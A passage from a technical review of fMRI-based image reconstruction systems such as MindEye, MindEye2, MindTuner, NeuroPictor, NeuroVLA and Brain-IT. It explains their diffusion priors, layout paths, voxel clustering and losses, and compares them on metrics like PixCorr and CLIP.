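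MindEye's diffusion prior moves the predictions to where the generator expects them. The idea comes from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 text-to-image system, in which a similar network converts text embeddings into image embeddings. The prior is itself a diffusion model, but it denoises embeddings rather than pictures. During training, it receives a noised version $y_s$ of a photograph's true CLIP embedding $y$, the step number $s$, and the main network's output $b$ for the matching scan. It has to recover the clean embedding:

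$$L_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert y - g_\theta(y_s, s, b) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

For a new scan, the prior starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by $b$. This produces an embedding that resembles a real one and fits the scan. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus 0.3 times the prior's loss, and the whole content path trains at once. The contrastive loss acts on a separate output because Scotti and colleagues found that a single embedding could not work well for both matching and reconstruction.

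In a test on subject 1 without a rough image, a version without the prior scored 77.3% on CLIP and 73.2% on Alex(2). It predicted the CLIP embedding directly, by minimising squared error, and kept the separate output for matching. With the prior, the scores were 95.0% and 91.6%, probably because a squared-error prediction averages over all the embeddings that would fit an ambiguous scan, and the average may not resemble any real picture. The prior produces one plausible embedding instead.

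Because the prior starts from random noise, it gives a different embedding each time it runs. MindEye generates 16 images per scan and keeps the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to the contrastive embedding. This selection uses only the scan, not the original photograph.

### MindEye's rough image

A second, separately trained network predicts the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, an array of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. Its main loss is the mean absolute error, which worked better here than squared error. An additional contrastive loss pulls its internal features towards those of VICRegL, an image network good at dividing pictures into regions. The decoded picture is blurry and shows little recognisable content, but its colours and large shapes are often in the right places.

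Scotti and colleagues use a strength setting to control how much the rough image influences the result. At 0, the generator ignores the rough image and starts from pure noise, and at 1 it returns the rough image unchanged. They chose 0.15, so the generator reworks most of the picture.

### How much the rough image contributes

Both papers include an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. The table shows the results for subject 1.

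| System and version | PixCorr | SSIM | Alex(2) | Alex(5) | Incep | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser, rough image only | 0.358 | 0.437 | 97.7% | 97.6% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Brain-Diffuser, content only | 0.143 | 0.302 | 85.6% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 92.6% |
| Brain-Diffuser, both | 0.305 | 0.367 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| MindEye, rough image only | 0.456 | 0.493 | 87.1% | 84.1% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
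| MindEye, content only | 0.209 | 0.318 | 92.8% | 98.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| MindEye, both | 0.390 | 0.337 | 97.4% | 98.7% | 94.5% | 94.6% |

As in Brain-Diffuser, the rough image in MindEye roughly doubles PixCorr and leaves the CLIP score almost unchanged. Raising MindEye's strength from 0 to 0.15 lifts PixCorr from 0.209 to 0.390, but raising it further to 0.5 adds only another 0.039 and lowers the CLIP score to 92.3%. At 0.7, the CLIP score falls to 87.5% because the generator has too few steps left to turn the blur into recognisable objects.

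MindEye's rough image matches the original better pixel by pixel, but Brain-Diffuser's is much easier to identify from AlexNet's second layer (Alex(2)), at 97.7% against 87.1%. MindEye's smoother image probably has fewer of the edges and textures that this layer detects. But MindEye's content path preserves more layout than Brain-Diffuser's, with an Alex(2) score of 92.8% against 85.6%.

A later experiment points to the same division of labour. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged a person's scans for photographs that show a given concept, such as a zebra, and added the strongest part of this average to another scan before decoding it. At the stronger setting, PixCorr with the original picture was 0.182 when all of MindEye's paths received the altered scan and 0.280 when only the image-embedding path did. The new concept was about equally visible in both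 cases, but in the second the unaltered rough image kept more of the layout in place.

The same researchers warn that a generator can supply spatial structure by itself, citing PRISM, which produces convincing reconstructions from text descriptions alone. But a generator working from text can only produce a typical arrangement, and the ablations measure agreement with the particular photograph the person saw. The large rise in PixCorr must therefore come from information in the scan.

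Many later systems kept the two paths. *BrainCognizer* (2025) also starts Versatile Diffusion from a decoded image with blurred colours and contours. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) presents MindDiffuser, which decodes content and aligns structure separately. The paper reports that adding MindDiffuser to existing systems improved their structural accuracy on three datasets. MindEye2 is a partial exception because the rough image adds little to its richer embeddings.

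### Correct content in the wrong layout

Ozcelik and VanRullen show Brain-Diffuser's reconstructions, from four people's scans, of a test photograph of a highway with road signs. All of them show a highway and signs, but for some of the subjects the road runs in a different direction than in the photograph, and the details of the signs don't match either.

The caption "a highway with road signs" would fit the original and all four reconstructions. A high-level metric would probably score even the reconstructions with roads running in the wrong direction as correct, because few other reconstructions in the test set show a highway. At the pixel level, however, those reconstructions have asphalt where there should be grass or sky. A rough image reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out, since the full system, which uses one, produced these pictures.

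Brain-Diffuser also makes the opposite error. For a photograph of a clock against a complicated background, it put oval objects near the centre, about where the clock was, but none of them was a clock.

### The two systems on the eight metrics

Beliy and colleagues take the scores for both systems, like those in the Osaka row, from Scotti and colleagues, who recalculated them for the MindEye2 paper.

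| Metric | Better | Brain-Diffuser | MindEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | Higher | 0.273 | 0.319 |
| SSIM | Higher | 0.365 | 0.360 |
| Alex(2) | Higher | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| Alex(5) | Higher | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Incep | Higher | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| CLIP | Higher | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Eff | Lower | 0.728 | 0.648 |
| SwAV | Lower | 0.421 | 0.377 |

MindEye scores higher than Brain-Diffuser on all four high-level metrics. On layout, MindEye has a clearly better PixCorr, SSIM and Alex(5) are nearly tied, and Brain-Diffuser leads on Alex(2). The Alex(2) lead is uncertain, because MindEye is ahead by 94.7% to 94.2% in the original MindEye paper. MindEye's advantage in content also varies by source. On Incep, it is 3.3 points here and 6.6 points in the original paper.

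Brain-Diffuser and MindEye both use Versatile Diffusion, so a better generator can't explain the difference in their results. MindEye's selection of the best of 16 images may explain some of it, since Brain-Diffuser has no such step.

A retrieval test leaves out the image generator and measures how often a system finds the photograph that belongs to a scan among 300 candidates. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. MindEye's contrastive embeddings find the right photograph 84.1% of the time. Brain-Diffuser's score is 18.8% or 26.3%, depending on whether the search goes from scan to photograph or the other way. MindEye was trained for this kind of matching, so the gap exaggerates its advantage in reconstruction, but it shows that the scans contain far more detail about individual photographs than Brain-Diffuser's regressions extract.

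### One summary for the whole scan

Beliy and colleagues see a weakness in such systems, which typically use a fully connected layer to compress all the voxels into one global embedding and then predict every image feature from it. Different places in the visual cortex respond to different parts of the field of view, and colour, shape and kinds of object also involve partly separate regions. A single embedding mixes these signals before the system predicts what belongs in each patch of the picture.

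The description fits MindEye well. All 257 of its image vectors depend on the same 4,096 numbers, and the network for its rough image has the same basic design. The description doesn't fit Brain-Diffuser, which predicts each of its 257 vectors directly from all the voxels, using a separate linear regression with about 12 million weights.

Brain-Diffuser also learned how voxels relate to positions in the image. In another experiment with artificial scans, Ozcelik and VanRullen activated only the voxels that respond to a particular distance from the centre of gaze. Voxels for areas near the centre produced large objects in the middle of the picture. Voxels for areas further out produced objects closer to the edges and left the middle mostly empty.

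Yet Brain-Diffuser has a lower PixCorr than MindEye, so the global summary can't be the only cause of layout errors. A linear regression avoids the bottleneck, but it has to learn from several thousand photographs which of some 15,000 voxels matter for each patch, and nothing in its design favours the relevant ones. Brain-IT is meant to avoid both problems by summarising groups of similar voxels separately and predicting each image feature from the groups relevant to it.

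## MindEye2, MindTuner, NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA

The four strongest systems in Brain-IT's comparison, all from 2024, learn from several people at once, whereas MindEye learned from one person's scans at a time. Each therefore needs a way to feed scans of differently shaped brains into a single network. MindEye2 and MindTuner use a separate linear map for each person, while NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA convert everyone's scan to a common anatomical format. The four systems also control the layout of the reconstructed image in different ways, and none leads on every metric.

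### MindEye2: one linear map per person

The first layer of MindEye2 is a matrix $W_s$ for each subject $s$. It turns the subject's voxel responses $v$, between 13,000 and 18,000 of them, into 4,096 numbers. Everything after this layer, written $f$ here, is common to all subjects:

$$\hat y = f(W_s v)$$

Subject 1's matrix has about 64 million of the model's roughly 2.2 billion weights. A voxel in subject 1 and a different voxel in subject 2 might both respond to animals. If the two subjects' matrices map these voxels to the same position among the 4,096 numbers, $f$ can process both scans in the same way. Training tends to produce such matches because they reduce the errors of $f$.

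Scotti and colleagues trained the matrices and $f$ together, with nine trials from each of seven subjects in every batch. They then fine-tuned the model on the eighth subject's scans. Unlike most earlier methods of aligning brains, MindEye2 doesn't need people to look at the same pictures. This is useful in NSD because the only photographs common to all subjects are in the test set.

A linear map is less likely than a more flexible one to fit the noise in a small set of scans. Scotti and colleagues replaced the linear layer with the original MindEye's non-linear one in a reduced version of MindEye2 trained on ten sessions from subject 1. PixCorr fell from 0.292 to 0.225 and Alex(2) from 92.7% to 87.3%.

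Pretraining on other people's scans makes little difference when a subject has 40 hours of their own. For subject 1, MindEye2 has a PixCorr of 0.374 and a CLIP score of 93.6% with pretraining, and 0.376 and 92.6% without it. Its advantage over MindEye on the full data must come mostly from other changes, such as the linear layer and a new image generator.

### A generator that accepts 256 image tokens

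The generator is an adapted version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. SDXL normally works from text, but Scotti and colleagues fine-tuned its cross-attention layers to accept image embeddings from OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, a large open version of CLIP. This network represents a picture as 256 vectors, or tokens, one for each patch, with 1,664 numbers in each. The total of 425,984 numbers is more than twice the size of the embedding that MindEye predicts. The researchers dropped the text input because any text made the generated copies less faithful.

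Earlier generators of this kind produced variations on a picture, with the same content in a new arrangement. Scotti and colleagues wanted theirs to reproduce the picture exactly. Given the true embeddings of 30,000 COCO images, without any brain data, it reached a PixCorr of 0.676. Versatile Diffusion, which MindEye and Brain-Diffuser use, reached only 0.266 in the same test. Versatile Diffusion would therefore get much of the layout wrong even with a perfectly predicted embedding, which helps explain why those two systems depend on a rough starting image.

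MindEye2's generator starts from pure noise, so at this stage the layout comes from the tokens alone. The system still predicts a blurry picture, using a branch of the same network that predicts the tokens. When Scotti and colleagues fed this picture into the diffusion process, as MindEye does, the results got worse. They think the tokens already carry most of the low-level information.

### The refinement step

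The tokens predicted from a scan contain errors, and the generator often turns them into distorted pictures. MindEye2 therefore processes each picture a second time:

1. A linear model converts the predicted tokens into embeddings from a smaller CLIP network. GIT, a captioning program, writes a caption from these.
2. The ordinary version of SDXL adds noise to the distorted picture, up to the midpoint of the diffusion process, and removes it again under the guidance of the caption.
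3. The system averages the result with the blurry picture, pixel by pixel, in a ratio of 4 to 1.

The table shows the effect on the 40-hour scores.

| Version | PixCorr | SSIM | Alex(2) | Alex(5) | Incep | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 0.278 | 0.328 | 95.2% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 94.5% |
| Final picture | 0.322 | 0.431 | 96.1% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 93.0% |

The averaging probably accounts for much of the rise in PixCorr and SSIM, since blurry images score higher on both metrics than images with wrong detail. The Incep and CLIP scores fall, although the final pictures look more natural. SDXL may replace an odd but informative shape with a typical object that wasn't in the photograph. The caption has little influence. In a test on subject 1 with one hour of training data, an empty caption changed the Incep and CLIP scores by less than one point.

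Human judgments did not match the two content metrics. Scotti and colleagues showed 58 people recruited online an original photograph and two reconstructions, and asked which reconstruction was more similar to the photograph. In 1,200 such trials, the judges chose the refined reconstruction over the unrefined one 71.94% of the time. The researchers conclude that the field should examine its standard metrics more critically.

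Another 1,200 trials compared MindEye2 with Brain-Diffuser using one hour of training data. The judges preferred MindEye2 only 53.01% of the time. When they chose Brain-Diffuser, both images were often poor, but MindEye2's clearly showed the wrong thing, while Brain-Diffuser's was distorted but had traces of the right one. Refinement can thus hide signs that a reconstruction is uncertain.

Beliy and colleagues use both the 256-token generator and the refinement step in Brain-IT, but they adjust the generator further during training.

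### MindTuner: small corrections for a new person

In *MindTuner*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept MindEye2's pretraining but changed how the system adapts to a new subject. They argue that a linear map captures what people's brains have in common but misses individual peculiarities, which they call a visual fingerprint. The term comes from an experiment in which people saw a target flash up and then moved a cursor to where it had been. Each person's errors followed a stable pattern, with a similarity of 0.71 between two measurements of the same person and 0.22 between different people.

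MindTuner uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large networks cheaply. The pretrained weight matrix $W$ of a layer stays fixed, and training changes only a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

MindTuner uses a rank of 8, so $A$ reduces the layer's input to eight numbers and $B$ expands these to the size of the output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but its correction has only 65,536. One hour of scans gives only 750 trials, and adjusting fewer weights limits how much of their noise the model can memorise.

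Gong and colleagues also added what they call Skip-LoRAs, which lead directly from the voxels $v$ to each layer of the shared network. If $m_h$ is the output of layer $h$ and $g_h$ is the pretrained layer, then

$$m_h = g_h(m_{h-1}) + B_h A_h m_{h-1} + \sigma(B'_h A'_h v)$$

The function $\sigma$ makes the last term non-linear. The training loss penalizes correlation between this term and the rest of the sum, so that the term contributes something new. The additions total 12.3 million weights, or 0.56% of the model.

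Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary LoRAs. In a test with one hour of subject 1's scans, they raised PixCorr from 0.235 to 0.261, and adding the Skip-LoRAs raised it only to 0.264. When Gong and colleagues made the first linear map itself non-linear, PixCorr dropped to 0.191 and every other score fell too. These results are therefore clearer evidence for small personal corrections in general than for non-linear fingerprints.

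MindTuner also changes the text used in the refinement step. MindEye2 generates its caption from the same predicted tokens as the picture, so if the tokens represent the wrong animal, the caption usually repeats the mistake. MindTuner uses a small additional network to convert the predicted image embedding into a text embedding, then guides the refinement with the closest of 80 category nouns, such as "dog". The nouns are COCO's object categories, which suits a test set of COCO photographs. For a picture of something outside the list, the system would still choose one of the 80.

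With 40 hours of scans, MindTuner and MindEye2 are almost tied. MindTuner is 0.8 points higher on CLIP and 0.3 lower on Alex(2), and their PixCorr scores are identical. MindTuner's advantage is clearer with one hour of data, where it scores higher on all eight metrics.

### NeuroPictor: controlling layout inside the generator

*NeuroPictor* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first projects the visual cortex responses in each scan onto a standard flattened map of 256 by 256 pixels. A given brain region is in about the same place on the map for everyone, so the system needs no separate input layer for each person. An encoder then divides the map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents it with 257 vectors, one for each patch and one for the whole map.

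Huo and colleagues trained this encoder on resting scans of about 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then trained the full system on about 67,000 scan-photograph pairs from all eight NSD subjects, and finally fine-tuned it for one subject at a time.

For the content, one part of NeuroPictor predicts the CLIP text embedding of the photograph's caption. A second part adds a correction, which can carry details missing from the caption. The sum replaces the text input of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

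NeuroPictor handles layout without a rough starting image. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network whose first half extracts features while shrinking the picture to a coarse grid, and whose second half enlarges it again. At each stage, the features form a map, a grid in which each position describes the corresponding part of the picture, so changing the numbers at the upper left of the map changes the upper left of the image.

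The layout network in NeuroPictor is a trainable copy of the first half of the U-Net. It receives features from the scan, arranged as a grid of 64 by 64 positions, together with the current noisy image. It produces 13 feature maps $F_i$, and the system adds them to the maps $G_i$ in the original U-Net:

$$\tilde G_i = G_i + \alpha\, Z(F_i)$$

$Z$ is a layer whose weights are all zero at the start of training, so Stable Diffusion begins unchanged, and training increases the scan's influence only as far as it helps. After training, the control scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scan determines the layout. Setting it too high makes the structure more accurate but the content less accurate.

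NeuroPictor's corrections act at every denoising step, whereas a starting image affects the layout only once and later steps can drift away from it. Huo and colleagues also trained the path from scan to picture as a whole, instead of first fitting the scans to a fixed blurry image. In one demonstration, they combined content features from one scan with layout features from another. The generated pictures showed the objects from the first photograph in the positions and poses from the second.

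### A high Alex(2) score with a low PixCorr

NeuroPictor scores 96.5% on Alex(2), the best of any system before Brain-IT. The layout network is the main reason. When Huo and colleagues removed it for subject 1, the Alex(2) score fell from 98.8% to 75.4%, while its CLIP score fell only from 94.5% to 89.9%.

The encoder also passes on 257 vectors for each scan. In a version without pretraining on several subjects' photographs, passing on only one vector lowered Alex(2) from 98.2% to 90.8% and PixCorr from 0.265 to 0.139. This is good evidence for Beliy and colleagues' view that compressing a whole scan into one embedding loses layout information.

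Yet NeuroPictor's average PixCorr is only 0.229, below that of Brain-Diffuser and even the Osaka system. Huo and colleagues suggest that the other systems benefit from their blurry starting images. A simple calculation shows how blur can help. Suppose that half the variance of a photograph lies in its large shapes and half in its fine texture. A blurred image with exactly the right shapes and no texture correlates with the photograph at

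$$\frac{0.5}{1 \times \sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.71$$

A sharp image with the same correct shapes, but with equally strong texture unrelated to the original, correlates at only

$$\frac{0.5}{1 \times 1} = 0.50$$

The sharp image scores higher on Alex(2), which depends on edges and textures. NeuroPictor's edges can be slightly out of place, which lowers PixCorr, but they can still be enough to pick out the right photograph in a two-way comparison.

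NeuroPictor's lead over MindEye2 on Alex(2) is small and uneven. MindEye2 averages 96.1%. NeuroPictor is ahead by 1.0 points for subject 1 and 1.7 for subject 2, nearly level for subject 7 and 1.1 points behind for subject 5. The training data also differ, since Huo and colleagues averaged the scans from repeated showings of each training photograph, whereas MindEye2 trains on single trials.

NeuroPictor sometimes confuses cats with dogs or men with women. In complex scenes, it can also leave out objects, such as the cars in a picture of cars and dogs.

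### NeuroVLA: three-dimensional patches and a language model

*Neuro-Vision to Language* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Beliy and colleagues list as NeuroVLA. The system keeps the scan in three dimensions. It resizes each person's scan to match subject 1's, which is 83 by 104 by 81 voxels, and cuts it into cubes of 14 voxels on each side. It discards the cubes outside the visual areas and processes the rest with a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of its input to each other.

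The same cube lies in roughly the same part of everyone's brain, so one model works for all four subjects without subject-specific weights. But each cube is about 2.5 centimetres wide and contains 2,744 voxels, and resizing a scan doesn't align the folds of the cortex, so the match is only rough. MindEye2's matrices can instead match voxels by their responses, wherever the voxels lie.

NeuroVLA predicts two things from a single summary vector: the photograph's CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding and its latent from an image autoencoder. The latent, heavily mixed with noise, provides the starting image. Without the latent, PixCorr falls from 0.265 to 0.093 and Alex(2) from 93.1% to 84.5%, so NeuroVLA depends on a rough image much as the 2023 systems do.

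The language model is Meta's Llama-3-8B, which normally takes vectors that represent words as input. Shen and colleagues convert the transformer's description of the scan into vectors of the same size and place them before a written instruction. They then fine-tune the model to answer questions about the picture the person saw. Participants in NSD saw cropped COCO photographs, and the original captions can mention objects outside the crop. Shen and colleagues therefore generated new captions for the cropped photographs and used GPT-3.5 to write longer dialogues about them.

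To reconstruct a picture, Shen and colleagues use Llama to write a Stable Diffusion prompt. The generator, Stable unCLIP, receives this prompt along with the predicted CLIP embedding and the noisy starting image. Because the language model might produce a plausible scene that isn't based on the scan, they located the voxels most relevant to a particular concept and set their responses to zero. In the examples they show, the corresponding object disappeared from the reconstruction, which suggests that it had come from the scan.

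### The lead on the CLIP metric

NeuroVLA scores 97.5% on CLIP, against 96.4% for Brain-IT. CLIP is the only one of the eight metrics on which Brain-IT isn't first. Neither paper includes a test of the cause, but two features of NeuroVLA probably contribute to its higher score.

Without its language model, NeuroVLA scores 96.1% on CLIP, slightly below Brain-IT. The written prompt improves the CLIP score because it specifies which objects to generate, and CLIP embeddings mainly reflect the things that captions mention. The prompt also raises the Incep score from 94.2% to 96.8%, but it lowers SSIM slightly, from 0.369 to 0.357.

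The other is the choice of embedding. The CLIP metric uses the final layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, the same network whose embeddings NeuroVLA learns to predict and uses to guide its generator. This could favour features that the metric measures. Brain-IT and MindEye2 start from the embeddings of a different network, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14. When Scotti and colleagues switched the reduced version of MindEye2 to ViT-L/14 and Versatile Diffusion, Incep fell by 3.8 points but CLIP by only 1.3. But the choice of embedding can't be the whole explanation, because the original MindEye also predicts ViT-L/14 embeddings and scores only 93.3% on CLIP.

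A photograph other than the one being reconstructed can still get a very high CLIP score. Huo and colleagues used each test photograph itself to search subject 1's roughly 9,000 training photographs for the most similar one. Scored as if they were reconstructions, these matches reached 98.3% on CLIP, higher than NeuroVLA's score, but only 78.2% on Alex(2). NeuroVLA has the lowest SSIM, Alex(2) and Alex(5) scores of the four systems.

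### The four systems side by side

The table gives the scores from Beliy and colleagues' comparison, averaged over subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7, with the best value in bold. They put all the systems in the 40-hour group, but NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA were tested on 982 photographs, which suggests that these two used the earlier release of 37 sessions.

| | MindEye2 | MindTuner | NeuroPictor | NeuroVLA |
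|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel grouping | One list per person, with a linear map to 4,096 shared numbers | As in MindEye2, plus small personal corrections | Patches of a flattened map of the cortex | Cubes of a resized 3D scan |
| Source of layout | 256 image tokens, with a blurry picture averaged in at the end | As in MindEye2 | Changes to the generator's feature maps at every step | Noisy starting image from a predicted latent |
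| Source of content | 256 image tokens and a decoded caption | 256 image tokens and one of 80 category words | Predicted caption embedding plus a correction | CLIP image embedding and a prompt from a language model |
| Test photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 982 | 982 |
| PixCorr (higher is better) | **0.322** | **0.322** | 0.229 | 0.265 |
| SSIM (higher) | **0.431** | 0.421 | 0.375 | 0.357 |
| Alex(2) (higher) | 96.1% | 95.8% | **96.5%** | 93.1% |
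| Alex(5) (higher) | 98.6% | **98.8%** | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Incep (higher) | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.5% | **96.8%** |
| CLIP (higher) | 93.0% | 93.8% | 93.3% | **97.5%** |
| Eff (lower) | 0.619 | **0.612** | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| SwAV (lower) | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.350 | **0.321** |

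## Brain-IT: how the system works

Roman Beliy, Amit Zalcher, Jonathan Kogman, Navve Wasserman and Michal Irani of the Weizmann Institute released Brain-IT as a preprint on 29 October 2025. They presented it at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in April 2026 and publicised it that September, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*.

The method seems to have changed little between the preprint and the conference paper. The version that Beliy and colleagues published in the ICLR proceedings has 35 pages, five more than the preprint, and an almost identical abstract. The conference poster shows the same design. An online summary of the conference paper lists the same main scores as the preprint and mentions two additions: an analysis of which brain signals the system uses for which parts of a picture, and a test on the artificial images of NSD-Synthetic.

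Like the strongest systems of 2024, Brain-IT learns from several people's scans at once and has to make them comparable. It groups voxels by what they respond to, whereas NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA rely on a voxel's location in the brain. Its central network, the Brain Interaction Transformer (BIT), then predicts features for individual parts of the picture. The researchers train one BIT for the semantic branch, which predicts the content, and another for the low-level branch, which predicts a coarse picture of the layout.

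### The Universal Brain Encoder

To find out what each voxel responds to, the Weizmann group uses an earlier model that works in the opposite direction, predicting a scan from an image. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) introduced this model as the Universal Brain Encoder. It has an embedding of 256 numbers for each voxel of each person. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to help predict the voxel's responses. The rest of the encoder is the same for all voxels and people, so the embedding has to account for every difference between voxels.

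The encoder predicts a voxel's response to a picture in three steps:

1. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, divides the picture into patches and describes each patch at five levels, from simple visual details to kinds of object.
2. The voxel's embedding determines how much each patch counts. A voxel in the early visual cortex may depend on a few patches in one place, and a voxel in a higher area on the whole picture.
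3. Small networks process the weighted averages of the patches, and the embedding determines how much each resulting feature counts.

In symbols, let $f_{lp}$ be the features of patch $p$ at level $l$, and let $k_{lp}$ be a vector computed from those features and the patch's position. If $e_v$ is the embedding of voxel $v$ and $q_v$ is a linear transformation of it, the average for level $l$ is

$$s_l = \sum_p a_{lp}\, f_{lp}, \qquad a_{lp} = \frac{\exp(q_v \cdot k_{lp})}{\sum_{p'} \exp(q_v \cdot k_{lp'})}$$

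The small networks turn these averages into features $m_j$. Each feature has a learned vector $u_j$, and the predicted response is

$$\hat r_v = \sum_j (e_v \cdot u_j)\, m_j$$

Training uses about 72,000 photographs that the eight NSD subjects saw, without the shared test photographs. It minimises

$$L_{\text{enc}} = 0.1\,\text{MSE}(\hat r, r) - 0.9\,\cos(\hat r, r)$$

where $r$ contains the measured responses of many voxels to one photograph. The mean squared error (MSE) penalises mistakes in individual responses, while the cosine rewards the right pattern across voxels.

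In the encoder paper, Beliy and colleagues report that the encoder accounts for 69% of the variation in the scans that is not due to noise, averaged over subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7, compared with 58% for the best earlier encoder in their comparison. Predictions from Brain-IT's encoder are weakest in areas that respond to written words, partly because the signal there is noisier.

Voxels that respond to similar things end up with similar embeddings, even in different people. When the researchers grouped the embeddings of subjects 1 and 2, who had seen different training photographs, some groups consisted of voxels that responded most to food, faces, text or outdoor scenes. The two subjects' matching groups were in nearby parts of the brain, but more than half of the positions in each group differed between them on a standard anatomical map, so location is only a rough guide to what a voxel does.

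### Sorting voxels into 128 clusters

Beliy and colleagues pool the encoder's embeddings for all eight subjects, about 316,000 voxels in total, and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. This model treats the embeddings as 128 overlapping clouds of points:

$$p(e) = \sum_{k=1}^{128} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(e;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cloud $k$, $\Sigma_k$ describes its shape, and $\pi_k$ is its share of the points. Each voxel joins the cluster most likely to have produced its embedding:

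$$k(v) = \arg\max_k \; \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(e_v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each person has about 40,000 voxels, so a cluster contains roughly 300 of each person's voxels on average. Each cluster should contain the same kind of voxel in everyone, so the system can process it the same way for all subjects.

### From voxels to tokens

Brain-IT next summarises each cluster as a token, a vector of 512 numbers. For this step, every voxel has a second 512-number embedding, $d_v$, which differs from the encoder's embedding because training optimises it for predicting images from scans. Brain-IT multiplies $d_v$ by the voxel's response $x_v$ in the current scan.

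Each cluster also has a learned embedding $c_k$, common to all subjects, which determines how much each voxel contributes to the token. Leaving out a scaling factor and some learned matrices, the token $T_k$ is

$$T_k = \sum_{v \in k} w_{kv}\, x_v d_v, \qquad w_{kv} = \frac{\exp(c_k \cdot x_v d_v)}{\sum_{u \in k} \exp(c_k \cdot x_u d_u)}$$

The sums include only the voxels in cluster $k$. Suppose a cluster has three voxels, with responses of 2, 1 and 0, and $c_k \cdot d_v = 1$ for each. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token is $1.33\,d_1 + 0.24\,d_2$. The weights depend on the scan as well as on the learned embeddings, so a voxel can contribute most of the token for one picture and little for another.

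The voxel embeddings, about 20 million numbers per person, are the only part of BIT that differs between people. MindEye2's input matrix for subject 1 has about 64 million numbers, even though MindEye2 uses fewer than half as many voxels.

During training, Beliy and colleagues randomly draw 15,000 voxels with replacement for each example, so an example contains about 12,500 different voxels. This saves memory and makes it harder for the model to rely on a few particular voxels.

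### From tokens to positions in the picture

The 128 tokens go into a transformer, which combines them using two kinds of attention. One is self-attention, in which each token takes in information from the others. For example, the token for a cluster that responds to faces could change depending on the tokens for early visual areas.

Cross-attention passes information from the brain tokens to the image. BIT has a learned query vector for each feature it predicts, usually one per position in the image. Each query assigns a weight to every brain token, and the result is a weighted sum of the tokens. The query for the upper left of the image can therefore draw mainly on clusters that carry information about that area.

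The process starts with one cross-attention layer, followed by five blocks that each contain a self-attention and a cross-attention layer. Each of these layers has eight heads, which compute separate sets of weights. A final layer converts each query's result to the size of the feature it predicts.

BIT applies self-attention only to the brain tokens, so it predicts each position without directly using its predictions for neighbouring positions. This is probably why the researchers can train the low-level branch on a random sample of positions in each example.

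### The semantic branch

The semantic branch predicts the same 256 OpenCLIP tokens as MindEye2, one for each patch in a grid of 16 by 16. In the first stage of training, BIT learns to match the photograph's true tokens $y_i$ with its predictions $\hat y_i$:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i=1}^{256} \lVert \hat y_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

A model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict averages that may not resemble any real picture. MindEye addresses this problem with a diffusion prior. Brain-IT instead trains the generator to work with BIT's predictions.

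This happens in a second stage, which trains BIT and the generator from MindEye2 together. The loss is the ordinary diffusion loss, with BIT's prediction as the condition:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \hat y) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the photograph the person saw. The generator must remove its noise using tokens that BIT predicted from the scan, so it can learn which parts of those tokens are reliable. BIT's predictions can also move away from the original CLIP embeddings if other values guide the generator better. The first stage takes 60 passes through the training data and the second takes 10. The preprint includes no test of the system without the second stage, so that stage's contribution to the scores is unknown.

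### The low-level branch

The low-level branch predicts features from VGG-16, an older network for classifying photographs. Beliy and colleagues reduce the photographs to 112 by 112 pixels and take features from five of the network's layers, ranging from early to late. In the first two layers, they combine the features from each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring positions.

| VGG layer | Grid of predicted tokens | Number of tokens | Sampled per training example |
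|---|---|---|---|
| 1_2 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 512 |
| 2_2 | 55 × 55 | 3,025 | 512 |
| 3_3 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 128 |
| 4_3 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 64 |
| 5_3 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 16 |

For a new scan, BIT predicts all 7,190 tokens. It learns them with the InfoNCE loss, a contrastive loss like the one in MindEye. MindEye matches a scan to a whole photograph, whereas BIT matches each predicted token $p_i$ to the true VGG token $g_i$ for one small part of the photograph:

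$$L_{\text{low}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(p_i \cdot g_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(p_i \cdot g_j / \tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the true token and other tokens from the same layer, and $\tau$ is again a temperature. The researchers apply the loss to each layer separately. A prediction that would fit almost any photograph gets a high loss because it doesn't single out the right token.

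A branch trained to predict VGG features may have some advantage on the Alex(2) and Alex(5) metrics, because both use AlexNet, which detects similar features.

Brain-IT still has to turn the predicted features into a picture. Since BIT predicts the features at different positions and layers separately, there may be no picture that matches all of them. Adjusting pixels directly to fit the features could also produce meaningless fine patterns. Beliy and colleagues avoid this with Deep Image Prior, a technique that Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced in 2018.

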